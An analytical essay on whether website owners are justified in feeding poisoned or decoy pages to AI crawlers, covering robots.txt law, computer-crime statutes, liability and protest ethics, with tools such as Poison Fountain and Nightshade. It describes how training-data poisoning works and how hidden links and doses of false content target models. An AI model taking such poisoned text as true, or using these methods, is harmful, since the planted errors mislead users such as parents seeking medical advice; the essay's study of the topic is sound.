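The media company Ziff Davis alleged in court that OpenAI's GPTBot had collected pages that Ziff Davis's robots.txt files disallowed, and that this broke the US ban on circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. A federal judge dismissed the claim in December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn (quoted in Goldman, *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*). Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations about industry practice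 and OpenAI's understanding of the files, but the judge refused (Stein, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

This means that robots.txt isn't a lock, but an operator who reads it and scrapes anyway still knows that the owner refused. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the ruling leaves the larger legal question open because it interprets only one statute. Ignoring the file might still count as a trespass or help to prove a breach of contract. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that an operator who sees a block in robots.txt should assume the site's terms forbid scraping too, and read them.

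European copyright law gives a refusal more force. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy lawfully accessible text to analyse it by computer unless the owner has expressly reserved that right, for example in a machine-readable form.

The first premise is therefore reasonable for an owner who has written a refusal. Bailey doubts that robots.txt is worth using, and suspects that a long list of banned AI crawlers would attract unscrupulous operators looking for exclusive content. Bailey relies instead on the lack of consent, which is a weaker basis for retaliation because anyone who publishes an open page expects strangers' software to fetch it, and an operator can't know which uses the owner would mind.

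Owners also need some evidence for the second premise. If robots.txt disallows the altered pages, any crawler that fetches one has ignored the file or never read it. An owner who replaces ordinary pages whenever a detector flags a visitor has much less evidence, and a person mistaken for a crawler hasn't ignored anything.

### Whether anyone can lie to a crawler

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person so that they will believe it. A crawler isn't a person, so by this definition a cooking site that sends one the wrong oven temperature hasn't lied to it.

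But people can lie to each other through machines. Someone who enters a false income on an online tax form is lying to the tax authority, even if only software processes the form. The cooking site's owner may be lying to the crawler's operator in the same way. The comparison isn't perfect, because the tax authority asks a specific question and requires a true answer, while a crawler copies whatever it finds.

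Deception is broader than lying. *What counts as a lie?*, an online essay, proposes that a message is deceptive if the sender expects it to make the receiver more surprised to learn the truth. Surprise is measured as −log₂(p), where p is the probability the receiver gave to the truth. This definition suits language models because they assign probabilities to words. Suppose a model gives the correct temperature in a recipe, "180 degrees", a probability of 0.8, and training on a poisoned version lowers it to 0.4. The model's surprise rises from 0.32 bits to 1.32 bits. By this test, the site owner can deceive a model whether or not it has beliefs. An article about volcanoes wouldn't change the model's surprise at the correct temperature, but it would mislead the crawler's operator about what the site publishes.

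A false signal may stop being deceptive once everybody expects it. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a predator that copies its prey's mating flashes. If the prey learn that a flash is as likely to come from a predator as from a mate, the flash no longer misleads them. Similarly, if poisoning became "the norm", as Iocaine's documentation urges, AI developers could learn to distrust pages from sites that refuse crawlers. But a parent asking a chatbot about a recipe would still have no reason to distrust its answer.

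The third premise also raises a dispute about who has a right to the truth. The French writer Benjamin Constant argued in 1797 that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. Kant replied that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Most people side with Constant about the murderer, and by his principle a crawler operator that ignored a site's refusal has a weak claim to an accurate recipe.

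However, an owner who doesn't owe the operator a true answer could refuse to answer. Lying to the murderer seems justified partly because silence might give the victim away. Makers of crawler traps similarly claim that blocking a crawler lets its operator know the crawler has been spotted. If they are wrong, blocking the crawler would protect the owner just as well as deceiving it.

### Whether deception is necessary

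The evidence that blocking backfires is limited, and even if it does backfire, a harmless decoy would hide the detection from the crawler just as well as a poisoned page would.

The honest alternatives that would work depend on the owner's complaint. If it is about money, the owner can charge crawlers for access. Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They've Struggled to Block* describes sites that do this. The server can answer a crawler with a "payment required" code and a price, then send the page once the crawler's operator agrees to pay.

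An owner who objects only to training can add a canary string, a long random code that marks a document to be left out of training data. Developers can find the code with a simple text search and remove the document. If a model can complete the code, it has probably trained on a page that contained it. A canary string doesn't interfere with readers or chatbot answers, but it depends on developers' goodwill as much as robots.txt does. Some developers probably filter for these codes, though imperfectly, and a scraper can delete the code and keep the text.

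A login wall doesn't depend on the crawler operator's goodwill. It also makes the refusal clearer in law, because the crawler has to get past a barrier. But it drives away casual readers and hides the pages from search engines, which would be a serious drawback for a recipe site.

Owners can also sue. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists copyright infringement and breach of contract among the possible claims against scrapers. *IP Tech Knowledgy*, from the law firm Gordon Feinblatt, suggests adding fake content or watermarks that reveal copying, to gather evidence for such a claim. This is a much milder deception than poisoning, because one invented detail that nobody would act on can show who took a page.

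These alternatives work badly against a disguised crawler that sends its requests through thousands of home internet connections. Its operator won't pay or look for canary strings, and the site owner doesn't know whom to sue. An owner who wants to keep it out has few good options other than a login wall, so the case for deception is strongest against this kind of crawler.

Some people defend poison as a deterrent. Ben Zhao, who developed the image-poisoning tool Nightshade, sees it as a form of copyright protection that makes training on unlicensed work too risky, according to Communications of the ACM. But poison can deter crawler operators only if they know about it. Ars Technica reports that site owners are discouraged from revealing that they use Nepenthes, so that crawlers face unknown consequences. A notice that the site serves false pages to crawlers that ignore robots.txt would deter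 operators better and would also warn anyone who later used the data.

Courts have long been suspicious of hidden traps. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser injured by a spring-loaded shotgun in an empty farmhouse. A false recipe served to a suspected crawler is far less dangerous, but it also works without anyone deciding whether the particular visitor deserves it.

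### Whether the harm falls on the operator

Bailey expects widespread poisoning to make AI output "less accurate, and therefore less desirable", which might push companies to ask for permission. That pressure depends on customers getting inaccurate answers, so the site owner can't easily excuse the harm to them as a side effect. A maze doesn't need to mislead customers, because it costs the crawler's operator money as soon as the crawler starts requesting useless pages.

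If an AI model repeats a planted error, both the company that failed to catch it and the person who planted it can be responsible. A supermarket should inspect its jars, but its failure to do so wouldn't excuse someone who tampered with them. Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison* considers the argument, made about Nightshade, that AI companies are responsible for checking what their models say, but adds that the public would have to put up with unreliable models if the companies failed.

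The company that trains on a poisoned page may also not be the one that ignored the site's refusal to be crawled, because it may have downloaded the page in an archive without ever sending a crawler to the site.

### Three pages compared

Suppose a children's health charity has disallowed every AI crawler in robots.txt, and a disguised crawler keeps fetching its advice on fever. The charity could send it one of three pages instead:

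- an accurate article about volcanoes
- Markov gibberish
- the real advice, with the maximum dose of a painkiller doubled

The first three premises apply equally to all these pages. If a chatbot fetches either of the first two, a parent who asks it about fever won't get the charity's advice, but also won't get a dangerous answer from the page. If it fetches the third, it may tell the parent to give a child twice the safe dose, and nothing the operator has done to the charity could justify that risk.

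The volcano article is probably more deceptive towards the operator than the gibberish, because it looks more like something a person would publish, but it is still one of the two safer pages. The main problem with the third page is the danger to other people. If the charity could be certain that only the operator's engineers would read it, most of the objection would disappear, though the page would still be a lie to the engineers.

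Most poisoned pages are less dangerous than one that gives a false dose. But an owner who relays a feed such as Poison Fountain's doesn't choose the errors, and so can't weigh this risk for each page.

Cloudflare chose true content for AI Labyrinth's decoys to avoid spreading misinformation. As long as the pages are accurate, the objection to the false medical page doesn't apply to them. The objection about waste still applies, because Cloudflare also designed the maze to "waste the resources" of crawlers, and downloading and storing a true page takes as much energy as a false one of the same length. A fluent true page may even use more of the operator's resources than gibberish, since it is likely to get further through the curation pipeline before a filter removes it.

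Schneier (2025), in *AI Data Poisoning*, expects an arms race between mazes and crawlers that wastes a lot of energy. Marcus Butler, commenting on that post, says his similar tool, Quixotic, generates its scrambled pages only once, when the owner publishes the site, to avoid such waste. This reduces the energy needed to make the pages, but crawlers still use energy to download and process them.

Bailey admits to feeling guilty about the environmental impact, but thinks that organisations do most of the harm and shift the blame to individuals. Bailey may be right, and one small site's maze uses little electricity, but its owner would still be choosing to add to the waste when refusing the crawler would use less. The strength of this objection depends on whether refusal works.

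### Whether it is a computer crime

No court seems to have ruled on whether serving altered pages to a crawler is illegal. Three Monash University academics, writing in Stuff, think data poisoning may carry criminal penalties under US or UK law, but say the legal position of individuals is unclear. They add that interfering with a model would probably breach its maker's terms of service. Those terms matter less to a site owner who has never agreed to them and only answers a crawler's requests.

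The main laws on computer damage were written with viruses and floods of traffic in mind. They differ in what a prosecutor would have to show:

| | US: section 1030(a)(5)(A) | UK: section 3 | EU: Articles 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The damage was unauthorised | The act was unauthorised and the owner knew it | The owner acted "without right" |
| State of mind | Intent to cause damage | Intent to impair a computer or its data, or recklessness about it | Intent |
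| Damage | Actual impairment of data or a system | None needed | Serious disruption of a system, or damage to its data |

None of these provisions has an exception for an owner whose robots.txt file the operator ignored.

#### The United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. The relevant clause, as published by govinfo, covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so deliberately damages a computer without authorization. The law defines damage as any loss of integrity or availability of data or a computer system.

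A web page is information, and a server transmits it. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concludes that poisoning a model probably violates this clause. But that conclusion is about a user who feeds bad input to a system that learns from its users, as people did to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. A website's owner sends a page only when the crawler requests it.

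The earlier *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) is less certain. It says the clause could plausibly cover poisoning, but asks when harmless input becomes malicious and at what point a learning system counts as damaged. A corpus that contains a false recipe still works normally as a computer file and holds an exact copy of what the website sent. The prosecution would have to argue that the falsehood itself impaired the data, or that it made the model worse. The second argument would need evidence that one site's pages measurably affected the model, which would be hard to find.

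*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical lender that trains a credit model on the public's ratings of behaviour as risky or cautious. Teenagers submit thousands of skateboarding pictures rated as cautious, and one of them gets a loan and defaults. The researchers see a case for applying the CFAA, but also a good case against it, because the teenagers used the system as its designers had built it. They compare this to *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine pay out. The court declined to treat this as hacking because the gambler hadn't bypassed any security. An operator whose crawler accepts text from anybody is in much the same position as the lender.

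Decoy pages with true text aren't automatically safer under this clause, because a system's availability can suffer whether or not the text is true. Calo and colleagues cite *Pulte Homes*, in which a court held that large numbers of calls and emails could count as damage if they reduced a company's ability to use its systems. A maze also ties up a computer, but the crawler requests every page and can stop at any time, whereas the company hadn't asked for the calls.

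A crawler's operator may face less risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) than the site's owner. Williams (2018), in *Automation Is Not "Hacking"*, argues that merely accessing public web pages can't be a crime under the act. When LinkedIn tried to block the scraping company hiQ, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the CFAA didn't apply to hiQ's actions. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) notes that the court pointed LinkedIn to other legal remedies. An owner who poisons pages in response to scraping could therefore be closer to committing a crime than the scraper, who may only have breached a contract.

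#### The United Kingdom

Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* carries a maximum sentence of ten years. It applies to anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and either intends to impair the computer's operation or the reliability of its data, or is reckless about doing so. The act doesn't have to cause any impairment, so an owner who serves poisoned pages hoping to spoil a model can't rely on evidence that a few pages probably won't spoil it.

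The hardest question is whether the crawler's operator has consented to receive the page. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer's servers an estimated five million emails. A lower court dismissed the charge, reasoning that email servers exist to receive email, but the High Court disagreed. Mr Justice Jack compared the company to a householder, who lets people use the letter box but doesn't consent to having it "choked with rubbish". He suggested asking what the company would have said if the teenager had asked for permission first.

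That test seems to count against poisoners, since no AI company would agree to receive pages designed to damage its model. But Lord Justice Keene distinguished emails that overwhelm a server from ones that are merely unwanted. He thought recipients might be taken to have consented to unwanted emails if they hadn't set up their servers to exclude them. A crawler's operator can easily exclude disallowed pages by obeying robots.txt. This seems a fairly good defence for serving a decoy, but a weaker one for serving a page meant to cause damage.

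The judgment also quotes an earlier case in which a bogus email, sent in another person's name, made a computer's data less reliable. A poisoned recipe differs from that email because it comes from the site it claims to come from, though its content is false.

#### The European Union

*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires most EU member states to criminalise certain attacks on computers, so a site owner's exact legal position depends on national law. Article 5 covers deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data on a system. A poisoned page fits this list poorly, because it adds a new file to the crawler operator's collection without changing the existing ones.

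Article 4 covers "inputting" data, which fits better, but only if it seriously hinders or interrupts the system's functioning. One maze is unlikely to do that to a large crawler. Member states also don't have to punish minor cases.

Article 7 matters more for toolmakers, because it covers people who distribute a program designed mainly for these offences and intend others to use it that way. LowEndBox quotes a warning from Iocaine's makers that it is "deliberately malicious software, intended to cause harm". The warning is honest advice to users, but a prosecutor could also use it as evidence of the program's purpose.

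An AI company might choose not to go to court because it would have to explain how it got the page, and perhaps admit that it had crawled the site despite a refusal or disguised its crawler as a browser.

### Liability to people who rely on a false page

A reader who acts on a planted error could sue the site's owner even if the owner committed no computer crime. The closest American precedents involve honest mistakes. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts.

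An owner who plants a false dose couldn't easily use the same defence because, unlike the publisher, the owner would know the dose was wrong. Under section 310 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, people who knowingly make a false statement can be liable for physical harm if they should realise that it is likely to lead someone to do something unreasonably dangerous. Courts are generally more reluctant to compensate people who lose only money.

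The claim would be simplest for a reader whom the site mistook for a crawler, because that person received the false page directly and the owner's server logs might prove it. A chatbot user would have to show that the chatbot's answer came from the site, and the owner would argue that the AI company should have checked it. The owner could also argue that no human was supposed to read the page. But an owner who knows that chatbots pass on what they find would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

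False pages about real people also carry a risk of libel. A commenter on Schneier's post worried that Cloudflare's generated pages might contain something legally actionable, and wouldn't want unmoderated text coming from their own domain. The danger seems small with articles about biology or physics but is greater with invented news, because a false accusation against a real person can be libellous once somebody reads it.

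## Whether sabotaging AI training is justified as protest

Some people serve poisoned pages to weaken AI systems in general, whether or not crawlers cause their own sites any trouble. They can't call this self-defence, so they need another justification, which depends on their goal. Some want creators to have more bargaining power with AI companies. Others want to punish companies for taking work without permission, or to slow AI down because they think it is dangerous.

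If every AI company agreed to pay for the text it trains on, poisoners who wanted bargaining power would have won and should stop. Those who wanted to punish the companies might continue because of past scraping. Those who feared AI would have no reason to stop, since a model trained on licensed text could be just as dangerous.

On their website, quoted by Futurism, Poison Fountain's makers say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. "In response", they write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

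People who use their feed may have other aims. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for the forum software Discourse, uses the feed against scrapers that "do not play nice". The plugin hides links to poisoned pages in a forum and, by default, uses robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away from them. Exempting crawlers that comply makes sense as a way to punish those that don't, but not as a way to reduce the danger from AI, because a company's models are no safer if its crawler obeys robots.txt.

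Hidden errors are an odd punishment, though, because a company won't know it has been punished unless it finds them, and once it finds them it can delete them.

### Bargaining power for creators

The bargaining argument is older than ChatGPT. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Data Leverage*, pointed out that technology companies depend on data the public produces, and that the public could use this to demand changes. They describe three methods:

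- **Data strike:** people withhold or delete their data, for example by leaving a platform.
- **Data poisoning:** people supply data that makes the company's technology work worse.
- **Conscious data contribution:** people give their data to a competitor they prefer.

A strike needs a lot of people, because a company with billions of pages will hardly notice if one website withholds its articles. Poisoning seems to give a small group much more power. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning 3% of a training set, or even less than 1%, noticeably changed a model's classifications. They suggest that a group could poison some of its data and demand something in return for the "antidote".

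A group of newspapers could serve false articles to crawlers, tell the AI companies, and offer them the true text under licence. A company could then discard everything from those newspapers. Vincent and colleagues note that poisoned data has the same effect as a data strike if a company detects and deletes it. The newspapers could have achieved the same result by blocking the crawlers, without publishing anything false.

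Poisoning does have one advantage over a strike. It also affects a company whose disguised crawlers take the pages despite a refusal. That company has to pay for better checks, do without the newspapers' pages or risk training on errors. But the newspapers can't bargain with the company unless they know it is behind the crawlers.

Vincent and colleagues rate poisoning as the hardest of the three methods to organise and the most doubtful legally and ethically, partly because it is deceptive and can harm other users. They think poisoning a shared resource such as Wikipedia would very likely do much more harm than good, because it would hurt readers and organisations that nobody meant to target. Poisoning Common Crawl could similarly hurt the historians and small AI developers who use it.

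Helping a competitor avoids most of these problems. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that if about 20% of a system's users gave their data to a rival, the rival could reach around 80% of the best performance it could get with everyone's data. That estimate may not apply to language models, which need enormous amounts of text and computing power. Helping a competitor is also no use to creators who object to every AI company.

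### Whether poisoning is civil disobedience

In an April 2026 article republished by Stuff, Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University argued that data poisoning can be a form of civil disobedience. They placed it in a tradition that includes Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus and labour sabotage such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. If AI companies, with the state's approval, are damaging people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work, they argued, poisoning may be an ethical response even if it is illegal.

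Poisoning is much more like what the hotel workers did than what Parks did. Parks broke the law openly, and the police arrested her. The hotel workers acted in secret, and the salt ended up in the coffee of guests who had done nothing to them.

Tanner and colleagues quote the American philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". But in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls defines it narrowly, as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or government policy. His theory covers only societies that are already nearly just, and it sets several conditions.

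**Publicity.** Protesters have to act openly and give fair notice. Poison Fountain's makers announced the project publicly, but they are anonymous. According to Red Hot Cyber, there are five of them, and some work for major American AI companies. The makers need publicity to recruit website owners, but each poisoned page has to go unnoticed or the AI company will remove it. So the companies have been given notice of the campaign, but not of which pages it affects.

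**Accepting the penalty.** Rawls argued that protesters show their sincerity and their respect for the law by accepting the legal consequences. Anonymous organisers avoid any consequences, including from their employers. But there may be no legal penalty to accept, since no court seems to have ruled on poisoned pages. If serving them is lawful, it isn't civil disobedience, and its defenders don't need to justify breaking the law, though they would still need to justify the deception.

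The **last resort** condition requires protesters to have made the normal appeals in good faith and failed, though they needn't have tried every legal option. Futurism noted that many copyright lawsuits and campaigns for regulation were under way when Poison Fountain launched. The project's anonymous source told The Register that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons". This is a prediction that the legal options will fail, made before some of them had been fully tried.

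Rawls would mostly reserve civil disobedience for clear violations of basic liberties and equal opportunity. He thinks economic policies are usually a poor target, because people can reasonably disagree about their effects and find it hard to set aside their own interests. By this standard, a threat to elections is a better reason for civil disobedience than illustrators' loss of income.

**Sparing third parties.** Rawls says only that protesters must allow for possible injury to innocent people. Tanner and colleagues admit that such injury is a serious problem for poisoning, because people trust AI systems too much and may act on the errors. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* expresses sympathy for artists and authors but similarly objects that adding false information worsens a problem AI's critics already complain about.

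Harm to bystanders doesn't automatically make a protest wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the example of a legal strike by ambulance workers, which may hurt people more than minor vandalism would. But patients can find out about the strike and look for another way to reach the hospital. People who ask a chatbot a question don't know that someone has planted an error, so they can't avoid it.

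Rawls also asks what would happen if every group with an equally good case protested in the same way. For poisoning, these might include musicians, journalists, programmers and people who fear human extinction. A few groups poisoning their pages would probably have little effect on AI companies, but if all of them did it, the web's public archives would become less reliable for everybody. Rawls proposes that the groups coordinate to limit the total amount of protest, which would be hard when many participants are anonymous.

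### The case for covert resistance

Many philosophers think Rawls's conditions are too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who reject the requirement to give advance warning, because a warning lets the authorities stop the protest. For example, anti-nuclear activists who announce that they will enter a military base won't get in. Similarly, a site owner who gives AI companies a list of poisoned pages tells them which pages to delete.

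Other critics would also allow protesters to act in secret, provided they take responsibility later, as Edward Snowden did after leaking American surveillance documents. A poisoner could do this by publishing their name and a list of the altered pages once a model had trained on them, which would also help people repair the damage. With Poison Fountain, the list would have to come from the participating websites' logs, because the feed generates a new page for every request.

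Some philosophers drop the requirement of civility. Candice Delmas and Ten-Herng Lai use the term "uncivil disobedience" for principled lawbreaking that may be covert, evasive, violent or offensive, and hold that it can be justified. Even Rawls accepts that militant resistance, whose participants may try to escape punishment, is sometimes justified, though he doesn't discuss when. He also mentions people who secretly broke fugitive slave laws, and it would be absurd to say that they should have told the authorities first.

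The best defence of Poison Fountain's secrecy is that if its makers are right that AI threatens humanity and that governments won't stop it, they can hardly be expected to give their names and wait for a fair hearing. Their talk of "weapons" also sounds more like militant resistance than an appeal to the public's sense of justice.

But an act can be wrong even when keeping it secret is acceptable. Hiding a fugitive from slavery directly protected that person, whereas poisoning a web page protects people only if enough of the poison reaches dangerous AI systems and slows them down. Tree-spiking is a closer comparison. Activists drive metal spikes into trees to stop loggers from cutting them down, and a spike can break a saw and injure a worker who had no part in the decision to log the forest, whether or not the spiking saves it.

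### Whether poisoning would slow dangerous AI

Even if advanced AI is extremely dangerous, poisoning helps only if it delays the companies closest to building it, and nobody seems to have shown that poisoning has delayed any model. In the Hacker News discussion started by atomic128, one commenter said the largest companies usually have a huge, well-funded division for data quality. Another said that most recent progress had come from post-training, which poisoned web pages would hardly affect. Someone pointed out in reply that companies still need new web pages to keep their models up to date, and that poison makes those pages more expensive to filter.

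That extra cost might cause some delay. Suppose a company takes 40 weeks to prepare its data and train a model, and filtering out poison adds a week. The model arrives 2.5% later. The company can then reuse the filter, so the next delay should be shorter unless the poisoners have found a way round it. One commenter predicted that AI companies would treat Poison Fountain as free material for improving their filters.

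Poisoning might increase the leading companies' advantage, because smaller developers depend more on public datasets and so could suffer more. One commenter asked whether it would "cement the oligopoly". The effect is plausible but untested, because Zhang and colleagues examined only public filters and no company's private ones. A bigger lead might improve safety by reducing the pressure on leading companies to rush, but it would also leave fewer independent developers whose models outside researchers can study.

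Another commenter thought that any period when AI is worse gives people time for "real action" against it. The argument is reasonable if people use that time to pass a law or make AI safer. But it is hard to reconcile with the Poison Fountain source's claim that nobody can stop the technology, because it is then unclear what a few extra weeks would accomplish.

Poisoning could also make the resulting models less safe, though there is little direct evidence either way. When a commenter raised this, another replied "Good", because people couldn't lose trust in language models soon enough. But people lose trust when they notice errors, and Poison Fountain's errors are hard to notice, so a user might trust the model as much as before and get worse medical advice. A less reliable model can also be just as dangerous, since one that writes a few bugs into ordinary code might still be able to help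 with a cyberattack.

Poison is unlikely to slow AI without also hurting the people who use it, since the errors that would make a model less useful to its maker are the same ones its users would get. Even if poison has no effect on training, it can still harm people whose chatbots retrieve the poisoned pages directly. In that case, the sabotage would harm people without slowing AI.

### Whether it counts as resistance

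The Polish writer Marcin Wilkowski doubts that these methods are resistance. In *AI poisoning* (2026), he accepts that AI systems are easy to fool. In February, for example, Google's AI summaries described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. But fooling a system doesn't stop companies from exploiting creators' work or filling the internet with machine-made junk.

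Wilkowski answers the comparison with Parks. A tool such as Glaze protects only the pictures of artists who have heard of it and use it. These artists have to choose one kind of protection, while somebody who wants to copy their style can try many ways round it. Hidden instructions to a chatbot affect particular users until the company updates its defences. Neither method stops AI tools from improving, and that improvement is what threatens creative workers. Wilkowski thinks an effective attack would have to work everywhere and make AI useless for at least some of its most critical purposes. Wilkowski sees attacks on training data as an attempt at this, because developers have less control over that data.

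This seems too strict as a definition of resistance. Parks's refusal didn't end bus segregation by itself, and a strike that fails still counts as resistance. It is a better objection to the claim that poisoning is justified, because people who risk harming bystanders need a reasonable chance of success. But an attack that met Wilkowski's standard for success, by making AI useless for critical purposes, would do the most harm to people who rely on AI for those purposes, such as patients whose doctors use it.

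### Who takes part

Few people who discuss action against AI online discuss data poisoning. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts made between November 2022 and June 2026 in 25 Reddit communities. Twenty-one exist to oppose, support or argue about AI, and the other four discuss it more generally. The researchers searched the posts for the names of known tools and methods, then used a language model to pick out those about a concrete action against AI. These included posts that only asked about or discussed a tool, so an "action" in this study often isn't something anybody did.

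The model found 3,312 such posts, of which 151 (4.6%) concerned data poisoning. About 125 of these came from the 21 communities devoted to the dispute, where they made up roughly 7.4% of the 1,678 actions. Image cloaking was far more common there, with 564 posts. The researchers counted most posts about Nightshade as cloaking, although it is meant to poison image models, so a broader definition of poisoning would raise the figure. But the search missed most actions that don't involve a named tool, such as opting out of training, which may make poisoning look more common than it is.

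The people who post about these actions don't seem to be unusually abusive. They post more often than other authors and belong to more hostile communities, and after the researchers adjusted for both, the odds that they had posted something toxic were about 31% lower than for other authors in the same community. Without the adjustment, 27.4% of them had posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all authors. This is weak evidence that they are serious about their cause, as Rawls would require, because people can be polite without being sincere.

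Poison Fountain's developer wrote 53.6% of the 291 posts with a known author on its forum, r/PoisonFountain, and 22.9% of the 3,182 comments. In 39.5% of the forum's threads, someone claimed that the poison works, and in 16.3%, someone expressed doubt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of poisoning relies on a few developers who maintain a shared service, while most other participants promote, discuss or question it. Some website owners may use the feed without mentioning it on Reddit.

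The researchers didn't classify posts by motive, so the study doesn't measure how many people want bargaining power, punishment or a slowdown. It also leaves out a Reddit group about data poisoning, which AdNews calls r/poison. The group gained 46,000 followers within about seven months, so interest in poisoning may be growing faster than the study's figures suggest. But following a group takes much less commitment than running a website that serves poisoned pages.
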